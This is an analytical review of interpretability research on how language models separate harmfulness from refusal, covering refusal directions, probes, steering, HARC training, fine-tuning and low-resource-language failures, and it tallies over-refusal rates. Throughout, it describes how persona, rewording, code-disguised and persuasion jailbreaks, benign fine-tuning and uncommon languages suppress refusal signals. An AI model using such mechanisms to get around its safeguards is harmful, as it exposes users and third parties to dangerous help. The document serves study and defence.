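### What counts as a refusal

The inversion test also uses the word "refusal" in an unusual way. On LessWrong, an online forum where Zhao and colleagues described their work, a commenter called jamies asked whether the test's "refusal rate" was just the share of "No" answers. If so, jamies argued, the refusal direction had not produced a real refusal, because the model had answered the question instead of declining to. This might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal.

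Zhao confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. Zhao explained that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. It can make a model decline or produce other words with a negative meaning, depending on the context. Zhao suggested that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with certain tokens, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to output them. Whether models also have a general concept of declining to answer remained an open question.

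jamies then asked what would happen if the prompt didn't require "Certainly" or "No". Zhao expected a mixture, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes answering with something like "No". This was a prediction, but it would make a useful experiment. A model that said "I can't help with that" when asked whether baking a cake is harmful would be declining a question that has a safe and obvious answer.

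Zhao's reply strengthens the objection to the inference. If the refusal direction mostly promotes refusal tokens, and "No" is one of them, then the direction should produce an unchanged "No" regardless of the model's judgement. The reply does support the simple-output reading of this particular direction.

### Harmfulness directions for different risks

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did.

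The simple-output reading predicts this pattern. The pattern counts against the simplest form of the few-categories reading, in which one harm signal covers everything. A model with several related categories could still produce this pattern if those categories applied to many kinds of harm.

Some of the variation may also come from topic rather than harm, since a difference in means picks up both. Unless the harmless requests cover the same topics as the harmful ones, the harmfulness directions will differ even if the model uses a single harm signal. Matching the prompts better by topic could make these directions more alike. Topic should matter less at the last token of the template, where the coming response accounts for more of the activation.

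Maruyama and Pace's exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were close together, while the one for privacy was farther from them. But some of this pattern was already present before training, so the wording of the prompts must account for part of it. All seven directions were also computed by subtracting the same average, taken over one set of harmless prompts, and this shared term makes them look more alike.

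### Detecting harm when refusal fails

If a model's activations represent a request as harmful even when the model fails to refuse it, they could be used as a safety check. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether the activation at the request's last token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster, so it doesn't need a second model to read the prompt.

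Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. For jailbreaks that used persuasion on Qwen2, they report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On other kinds of jailbreak, Latent Guard's results were comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's.

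Every persuasion prompt in this test contained a harmful request, so accuracy here is the share of prompts that the detector flagged. Because a detector that flagged everything would score 100%, the researchers also tested harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard did particularly well on these, but it missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts. For those it missed, either the jailbreak had also kept the model from representing the request as harmful, or the distance to two clusters was too crude a measure.

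The test cases were successful jailbreaks, so the results show that information about harm often remains when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues found that this information also largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests with a linear classifier in all 12 models tested, including base models and versions that no longer refused. These classifier results may partly reflect the wording of the requests, and they don't show that the models use the information.

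### Training the two directions together

*HARC*, a July 2026 paper by Chua, Wu and colleagues, examines how the gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes from layer to layer, then trains models to close it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, then rose sharply at layer 28. The claim that a model encodes harmfulness and refusal separately is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a layer.

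Some jailbreaks lowered the projection onto only one of the two directions, which would not happen if harmfulness and refusal were a single quantity. At layer 27 of Llama, successful jailbreaks that gave the model a persona lowered the projection onto the refusal direction but left the projection onto the harmfulness direction high. Jailbreaks that reworded the request did the opposite. Requests disguised as code had low projections onto both.

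However, the model answered the reworded requests despite a high projection onto the refusal direction, so the projection at that layer and token doesn't determine the response. *HARC* describes all three kinds of jailbreak as suppressing a direction before the answer begins, but this doesn't explain why the model answered when the refusal signal was active.

The paper also computes directions from the first 32 tokens of the response:

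harmfulness direction = average over harmful answers − average over harmless answers

refusal direction = average over refusals − average over harmful answers

The average over harmful answers enters the two directions with opposite signs, so their cosine similarity would be −0.5 if the three averages were perpendicular and equally long. The measured values at layer 27 were 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A positive value means refusals lie further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do. Since a refusal contains less harm than the answer it replaces, the direction can't simply measure how harmful the text is. It may instead reflect the model's caution or the harmfulness of the request.

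The training method measures how closely the activation for each prompt aligns with the two directions, using cosine similarity. Let p_harm be the value at the last token of the request and p_ref the value at a post-instruction token. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training raises p_ref. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is the sum of any positive values of p_harm and p_ref, which pushes both down. A similar penalty applies to the response. Other terms teach the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its responses to harmless ones close to the original model's.

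After training, the two directions were more alike in the layers that the penalty targeted. A judge model rated responses to four kinds of jailbreak, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (full compliance). Two benchmarks, XSTest and CoCoNot, measured over-refusal:

| Model | Harmfulness of responses to jailbreaks | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
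| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

The smaller models became safer with little or no increase in over-refusal. In the larger models, over-refusal rose on both benchmarks. On CoCoNot, it more than tripled in Llama and rose more than fivefold in Qwen.

The penalties on the two directions contributed to the improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B, average harmfulness on three kinds of jailbreak was 0.233 after training without the penalties and 0.120 with them. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.400 without them and 0.173 with them.

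These results show that further training can reduce the separation between harmfulness and refusal. They are weaker evidence that the separation made the models vulnerable. The formula adds two independent penalties, so it raises p_ref on every harmful prompt where p_ref is low, whatever the value of p_harm. Raising p_ref alone might have worked equally well. *HARC* compares training on the prompt with training on the response, but doesn't test the two directions separately.

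Results improved least on requests disguised as code, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5 7B. The paper attributes this to the requests' activations being nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the penalty almost nothing to strengthen. But a penalty based on cosine similarity has its largest gradient with respect to the angle when the activation is perpendicular to the direction. A more likely reason is that the models were trained on plainly worded harmful requests and didn't learn to detect the same kind of harm in code.

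## Refusal failures in fine-tuned models and less common languages

The reply inversion test relied on steering, but models may also recognise harm without refusing in ordinary use. Chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data, and they answer requests in Amharic or Swahili that they refuse in English. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether such a model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it and answers anyway.

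### Probes frozen before fine-tuning

Llama 3.1 8B refuses to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and it began to answer. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a dataset of maths word problems.

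The researchers repeated this with eight chat models and five harmless datasets, which gave them 138 fine-tuned models. Three of the datasets contained general or coding instructions, and two contained maths or medical exam questions. In 84 of the fine-tuned models, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Of these, 81 were trained on the instruction datasets, and the other three were versions of OLMo 2 13B trained on GSM8K, a dataset that had little effect on refusals in the other models.

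Before any fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They trained one probe per layer at each of two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, which Zhao and colleagues had also compared. They then froze the probes' weights and thresholds and applied the probes to the fine-tuned models. Frozen probes test whether information about harm can still be read in the same way as before, whereas probes retrained on each fine-tuned model would have shown only that the information was still there in some form.

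The probes ranked requests almost perfectly, so the researchers needed a finer measure than AUROC. They used the separation between the two groups of scores:

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores

Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before it, so a value of 1 means no change.

| Measure | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
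|---|---|---|
| Median retention, 84 models with weakened refusal | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention, other 54 models | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any of the 138 models | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, models with weakened refusal | at most 3% | 39% (median) |

Fine-tuning left the separation between harmful and harmless requests intact at the last token of the request, even in a version of Ministral 8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. In the models with weakened refusal, the activations typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but this movement barely affected what the probe measured.

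After fine-tuning, harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones at the last token of the template. Models that answered harmful requests more often had lower retention at this token, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. Individual harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had also moved further than those they refused. Their median positions at this token were 0.39 and 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the last token of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

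One request asked how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home. After Llama was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the request's position at the template token fell from 0.97 to 0.30, yet the model still declined, calling the idea "not recommended" instead of giving a stock refusal. This is a single case, but it suggests that the signal at the template token tracks stock refusals more closely than caution in general.

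Part of the loss at the template token isn't specific to harm, since a frozen probe for request length also got worse there, with a median retention of 0.58 where refusal weakened and 0.72 where it didn't. But the harm probe's retention was more closely related to refusal. In all eight models, it was lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version where refusal hadn't weakened. The length probe showed this pattern in only two models.

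### Limits of the frozen probes

The near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from other sources, the AUROC at the request's last token was only 0.83 to 0.96 even before fine-tuning, and median retention was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusal. At the original threshold, the probe flagged 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests, so the finding that it misses at most 3% applies only to requests like those it was trained on.

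The probe at the template token flagged 97% to 99% of the same new requests, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 1% to 6% for the probe at the request's last token. Neither probe measures harm reliably, because the last-token probe misses many unfamiliar harms and the template-token probe seems to track how inclined the model is to refuse.

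A surviving harm signal is also less surprising than it sounds. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models that had never learned to refuse separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as chat models did, and that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.84. Cao and colleagues checked some surface features and found that retention at the request's last token was 1.02 for pairs of requests with equal word counts and 0.96 for XSTest's matched safe and unsafe prompts. These checks make length an unlikely explanation, but vocabulary is harder to rule out.

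The evidence on reasoning models is also incomplete. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reasons before answering, the signal at the request's last token was still present after all 15 fine-tunes. But after training on instructions, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so the researchers could not fairly compare its refusals before and after.

### The step from recognition to refusal

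If the harm signal survives, fine-tuning must weaken refusal somewhere after it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They copied activations from the original model into a fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins, and measured how strongly the model preferred refusal words to compliant ones. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference, which they took as evidence that the failure occurs in that layer.

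This result doesn't show which layer caused the failure. The model computes its first token from the final layer's activation, so copying that activation from a model that refuses would restore the refusal whichever layer was responsible. The effect's gradual growth with depth is better evidence, and it suggests that several layers contribute. In Cao and colleagues' study, the two groups of fine-tuned models also began to diverge well before the final layer, between 30% and 69% of the way through the network.

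Guo and colleagues also found that after a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals and bring the rate of harmful answers down to zero. Ten examples can't teach a model to recognise every kind of harm in the test, so it must have drawn on something it already had. It might also have learned to refuse more requests of every kind, but the benchmarks used to check for side effects measured knowledge and reading, not over-refusal.

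### Harmfulness scores in 23 languages

Languages provide a test in which the model's weights stay the same and only the prompt changes. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, translated the same harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

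| Group | Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Over 1% | English, Japanese | 87.9% |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Hindi, Korean | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | Under 0.1% | Amharic, Swahili | 43.9% |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they hadn't simply become unable to refuse selectively.

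To score harmfulness, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector v from the ten high-resource languages and scaled it to length one. A prompt's score is the projection of its last token's activation onto v, in the layer where removing v reduced refusals the most. In most languages, including ones where the models usually failed to refuse, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85. But in low-resource languages the scores of harmful prompts were lower.

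A toy example shows how a model can rank prompts perfectly and still fail to refuse. Suppose that it refuses whenever the score is above 6:

| Language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2, 4 | 8, 10 | 1 | Both |
| Low-resource language | −1, 1 | 4, 5 | 1 | Neither |

Adding 3 to each low-resource score raises the two harmful prompts to 7 and 8, so the model refuses both. The harmless prompts reach only 2 and 4, so it doesn't refuse them. Adding 6 would make it refuse one of the harmless prompts as well.

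In the real models too, adding v restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but it took a larger multiple than in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier to decide when to steer, adding v to prompts it judged harmful and removing v from the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to set the threshold, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Without those examples, the method made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful and harmless requests, so a threshold learned from high-resource languages doesn't always work for other languages.

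The models still answered many harmful prompts, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 67.8% of them, but the model answered even with v added. The clearest case was Qwen in Amharic, where the model answered 52.1% of all harmful prompts even though the classifier had flagged them and v was added.

The paper's title calls these "action failures", but that is hard to establish using the direction v. The researchers took v from the end of the prompt and chose its layer by the effect on refusal, so it is closer to Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction than to their harmfulness direction. The result also resembles what Cao and colleagues saw at the template token, where the ranking persisted but harmful requests moved towards the harmless side. A lower score could mean that the model recognises harm and fails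 to act on it, or that it recognises harm less strongly.

The models may also fail to understand the requests, and the judge that labelled the responses counted garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages. A model that recognises little more than the word for "bomb" could give a prompt a raised harm score without identifying what the user wants.

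### Three kinds of failure in Minionese

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to separate weak recognition of harm from failure to act on that recognition. Their benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish in Tier 1 to Yoruba and Zulu in Tier 4. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that has the same structure and similar length, which makes the test harder than comparing two unrelated collections. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group is paired with a request for a letter encouraging peace and support.

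For each language and layer, they measured a harm signal and a refusal signal and sorted the failures into three types:

- **Upstream:** the harm signal is too weak to lead to a refusal.
- **Downstream:** the model represents the harm, but something suppresses the refusal signal.
- **Mixed:** both signals are weaker than they should be.

Most failures in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B were mixed. A few in Tier 4 were upstream, and none were downstream. Probes trained separately for each language had an AUROC of at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3, but in Yoruba and Zulu the AUROC fell towards chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues concluded that the refusal mechanism stays intact in these languages but receives too little input.

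The sorting is only correlational, because the researchers did not change any activations. It also depends on a fixed refusal threshold of 0.95, which may not suit every layer because activations usually grow with depth.

### Agreement and disagreement between the language studies

Both studies found that when refusal fails, information about harm often remains, but the signal that should trigger refusal is too low. They disagree partly over terminology. Aziz and colleagues describe a low score as a failure to act on harm, while Ifebi and colleagues describe much the same pattern as a refusal mechanism that receives too little input.

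The two studies disagree about the least common languages. Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in all six of their low-resource languages, including Yoruba, where Ifebi and colleagues' probes scored close to chance. A probe trained on Yoruba should normally do at least as well as a direction taken from other languages, so the method of reading the activations probably doesn't explain the gap. The matched prompts are a likelier cause. Without differences in topic and style, a probe has to detect the harm itself, and a poor translation may obscure the few words that convey it.

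The two studies also differ on whether a strong enough harm signal always leads to refusal. Minionese found no failures downstream of the signal, but Qwen still answered many Amharic prompts after Aziz and colleagues added the direction. If the added signal was strong enough, something later in the model must sometimes block refusal. Alternatively, Qwen may not have understood the prompts, or the steering may have been too weak for Amharic.

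A third disagreement is whether languages share a harm direction. In Minionese, the harm subspaces (sets of directions built from probe weights) of English and the Tier 4 languages were almost perpendicular, at 85 to 90 degrees. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compared differences in means for English and five Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for them, and found a cosine similarity with English of about 0.90, an angle of 26 degrees. Sarvam's training covers these languages better than most models' training covers Yoruba, which may explain some of the difference. The method matters too, since even the Tier 1 languages were 40 to 65 degrees from English in Minionese. With thousands of dimensions and only 770 prompts per language, two accurate probes can have very different weights, so a wide angle between them is weak evidence that a model represents harm differently in the two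 languages.

Evidence from even less common languages suggests that models lose some of their ability to recognize harmful requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) measured how well harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters in Qwen2.5 14B, on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully apart). English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The clustering score depends on overall distance, so a single direction could still separate the prompts well even where the score is low. But the weaker effect of steering in Bashkir and Tajik suggests that a small shift in the refusal threshold would not be enough to correct the failures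 in those languages.

### What a surviving harm signal supports

The fine-tuning study gives the strongest evidence that models have a harm signal independent of refusal. The signal at the request's last token didn't fade in models that answer most harmful requests, as it should have if it were only an early sign of refusal. Base models also have a similar signal without any refusal training. The language studies support the same conclusion less firmly, because most of their measurements come from near the point where refusal forms.

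None of this shows that the signal is one abstract category. A probe trained on the earlier toy Model B could learn to add up the outputs of the model's fifty unrelated detectors. If fine-tuning weakened only the link between the detectors and refusal, that probe would still work, as would a probe trained on Model A, which has a single general detector.

Aziz and colleagues' classifiers were less accurate on a new set of harmful prompts written or edited by Indonesian speakers. Most of the drop came from prompts involving privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, while direct requests for help with malicious acts were easier to classify. Using ten directions instead of one raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, only from 0.776 to 0.810. A few dimensions are therefore enough to classify many of these prompts, but the score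 doesn't show whether they represent a general idea of harm or features that common examples share.

A surviving signal doesn't show that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token and leave open whether the signal at the request could help restore refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* comes closer to testing this, because its harm direction is nearly perpendicular to the change that produces a refusal. Adding the harm direction at every generated token made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. The harm direction can therefore cause refusals in that model. But when the researchers added it during a single pass through the network, its effect on refusal words faded within about two layers.

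## Fifty-five kinds of harm and the direction they share

A single probe trained on many kinds of harm may only add up the outputs of unrelated detectors, so training a separate probe for each kind is more informative. The probes for weapons, employment scams and racial hate should point in nearly the same direction if they all detect one general category of harm, but their directions should have little in common if the model has unrelated detectors.

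Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 such probes on Llama 3.1 8B. In almost every layer, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' total squared size. The choice of harmless prompts could have produced much of this result, so it is weaker evidence for the few-categories reading than it looks.

### One probe for each kind of harm

The harmful prompts came from CategoricalHarmfulQA, which sorts its prompts into 55 kinds of harm. For each kind, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. All 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, taken from Alpaca. Each probe's weights form a vector, so every layer has 55 directions to compare.

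The probes take as input what each layer's attention adds to the residual stream, because this worked slightly better than using the residual stream itself. Their average accuracy was 0.90 on test data from the same two collections, but each probe had only twenty prompts in total, with a tenth of the data used for testing. Each test covered just two prompts if the researchers split the data by prompt, and if they split it by token, the probes had been trained on other tokens from the test prompts.

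For a harder test, Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one classifier that labelled a prompt harmful if any probe did. They ran it on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. Its average accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It usually classified the maths problems correctly but missed many harmful requests, especially in the earliest and latest layers.

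Each miss is a harmful request that all 55 probes classified as harmless. A general category of harm should have helped at least one probe detect it. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2 7B, the probes missed even more of the harmful requests.

### What an effective rank of 1 requires

The effective rank of the 55 directions was 1 at the 95% threshold in every layer except the second-to-last. From this we can calculate how similar the directions must be.

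Take n vectors of length one, and suppose that every pair has a cosine similarity of c. The direction that best represents them all is the direction of their sum. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and c with each of the others, so its dot product with the sum is 1 + (n − 1)c. The squared length of the sum is n times that number. Projecting all n vectors onto the sum's direction and adding up the squares therefore gives 1 + (n − 1)c, out of a total of n:

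share of the first direction = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The other n − 1 directions divide the rest equally, with (1 − c)/n each. For 55 vectors to reach 95% with one direction, c must satisfy

(1 + 54c) / 55 = 0.95, so c = 51.25 / 54 ≈ 0.95

This is an angle of about 18 degrees between any two probes. Lower similarities give very different results:

| Number of vectors | Cosine similarity of each pair | Share of the first direction | Directions needed for 95% |
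|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 55% | 10 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 51% | 50 |
| 55 | 0.9 | 90% | 28 |
| 55 | 0.95 | 95% | 1 |

A high effective rank doesn't mean that a set of directions has little in common. Eleven directions with pairwise similarities of 0.5 need ten dimensions to reach 95%, even though they are about thirty times more alike than random directions in Llama's activation space. With 55 directions, lowering the pairwise similarity from 0.95 to 0.9 raises the effective rank from 1 to 28. The share of the first direction is usually more informative than the rank.

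An effective rank of 1 means that the probes were very similar, but the calculation assumes vectors of equal length. Shah and colleagues did not rescale the probes' weights, so probes with larger weights counted for more. In Qwen2, the effective rank also fell to 1, but only at lower thresholds.

### How shared harmless prompts make probes alike

The 55 probes all used the same harmless prompts, so they would have resembled each other to some extent whatever the harmful prompts contained. The same is true of Maruyama and Pace's seven directions.

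The effect is easiest to calculate for differences in means. Suppose that the harmful and harmless prompts don't differ at all, except by the accident of which ten prompts are in each set. Each set's average then misses the true average by a random error. In thousands of dimensions, such errors are almost perpendicular to each other and about equally long. Call the errors of two harmful sets e₁ and e₂, and the error of the harmless set e₀, each of length 1. The two directions are

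d₁ = e₁ − e₀ and d₂ = e₂ − e₀

Their dot product is 1, because only e₀ appears in both. Each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2. Fifty-five sets of random prompts, each compared with the same ten other prompts, would produce directions only 60 degrees apart, and one direction would account for 51% of the total.

Chance alone can't explain a share of 95%, so the harmful prompts must differ from the Alpaca prompts in some consistent way. That difference could be harm, but it could also be anything else that distinguishes the two collections. Suppose that each kind of harm shifts the activation by 1 in a direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. Suppose also that the collections differ in style, which adds a shift of size B in one further direction. Then

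c = B² / (B² + 1)

If B is 5, c is 25/26, or about 0.96, and the effective rank at 95% is 1. In this example the kinds of harm have nothing in common, and the probes agree because they all detect the style. If B measured a general signal of harm instead, the numbers would be the same.

Such collections can differ greatly in style. In the datasets that Llorente-Saguer used, every request in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, ended with punctuation, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes. Shah and colleagues took their harmful prompts from another collection, so they may not have had this problem, but a probe can use any similar difference.

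The probes' highest-scoring words also suggest that the probes had learned something other than harm. Shah and colleagues ran the probes on sentences from a dataset of text that can lead models to write toxic continuations. The weapons probe at one layer and the data theft probe at another shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The probes also gave high scores to a chef's "cooking weapons" and a "severe threat of thunderstorms".

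The remaining variation between the probes didn't match human categories of harm either. The researchers clustered the probes by their weights and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader groups of harms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the average across layers was 0.0003 and the best layer scored 0.072. With ten prompts per kind of harm, most of this variation could be noise. It could also contain category-specific signals that affect behaviour but that a probe trained on so little data might miss.

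Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories than refusal directions did, whereas the 55 probes hardly varied. The shared harmless prompts may explain part of this difference. Shah and colleagues did not give each kind of harm its own harmless prompts on the same topic, which would have addressed this problem. They also did not train probes for 55 harmless subjects, such as gardening and cooking, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If those probes also had an effective rank of 1, the original result would not be evidence about harm.

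### New probes after removal

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, which suggests that no single direction holds everything that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The new probes also resembled each other, although less closely than the old ones did. Their effective rank was 1 in all layers at a threshold of 84%, but in none at 95%.

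A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. The harmless average is (0, 0) and the harmful average is (4, 4). A probe that relies only on the first number, perhaps because it is less noisy, has the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves averages of (0, 0) and (0, 4), so a new probe can still tell harmful from harmless by using the second number.

Llorente-Saguer got a very different result by removing the difference in means. In four small chat models, new classifiers had an average AUROC of only 0.598, and in two of the models they did barely better than chance. Llorente-Saguer concluded that the harm signal was concentrated along the removed direction, but the fall in AUROC doesn't show this. In the toy example, the information is spread over both numbers, yet removing the difference in means, (4, 4), moves both averages to (0, 0) and leaves a linear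 probe with almost nothing to learn from. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

The direction also depends on how a researcher reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction from the last token of the chat template with one based on the largest value each activation dimension reached across the request's tokens. The two were about 73 degrees apart, and each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. So even when a set of probes has an effective rank of 1, meaning they lie along nearly the same direction, the model may still carry the same information along other directions.

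### Removing and adding the shared direction

To find out whether the model uses what the probes detect, Shah and colleagues removed all 55 directions from the attention outputs of five layers. They tested the model before and after the removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another safety benchmark. Llama Guard 3 judged 89 of the responses safe before the removal and 91 after. Removing only the main direction also gave 91 safe responses.

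Without these directions, the model should have given fewer safe responses if it needed them to recognize harm, and more if it needed them to write harmful text. A change of two responses supports neither explanation. The test was also weak, because the MLPs and the attention in other layers could still pass information about harm to the residual stream. Shah and colleagues suggested that the model used aspects of harm outside the 55 directions, which fits the success of the new probes.

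Steering along the main direction had a much larger effect. At the best setting, all of Llama's responses to JailbreakBench were safe, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly. AutoDAN automatically searches for jailbreaks. Steering cut its success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2.

This shows that a push along the direction can change behaviour, but not why. Shah and colleagues didn't compare its effect on safety with that of an equally large push in a random direction. The calculation of the main direction also doesn't determine its sign, so it isn't clear whether steering made the requests look more or less harmful. When they steered the residual stream instead, the share of safe responses varied widely and didn't consistently improve.

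### Probes that learn wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, object more generally that probes like these learn how harmful prompts are worded rather than what makes them harmful. They trained classifiers on the final-layer activation at a prompt's last token in each of seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

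On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was always above 98%. On datasets that the classifiers hadn't seen, it fell sharply:

| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
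| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share that the classifier flagged. Gemma's classifier labeled every HarmBench request harmless, probably because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. A classifier can separate those two datasets by grammar alone, and it would then label the instructions in AdvBench harmless because they are phrased like Alpaca's.

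Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and has no access to the model. Its accuracy on prompts from the training datasets was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate these datasets, but the probes may have relied on something else, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

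The next experiment tested what the probes relied on. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful prompt to be harmless while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased the harmless versions in different sentence patterns. The correct answer for both rewritten sets is "harmless". For probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, accuracy was:

| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
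|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Llama's probe flagged nearly four-fifths of the prompts that no longer asked for anything harmful, but hardly any of them after they were rephrased. Sentence pattern affected its output more than content did.

However, Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions. A probe that labels anything in GPT-4o's style harmless would also do well on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would test for this. The word substitutions may also have left some prompts sounding odd, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words.

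Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

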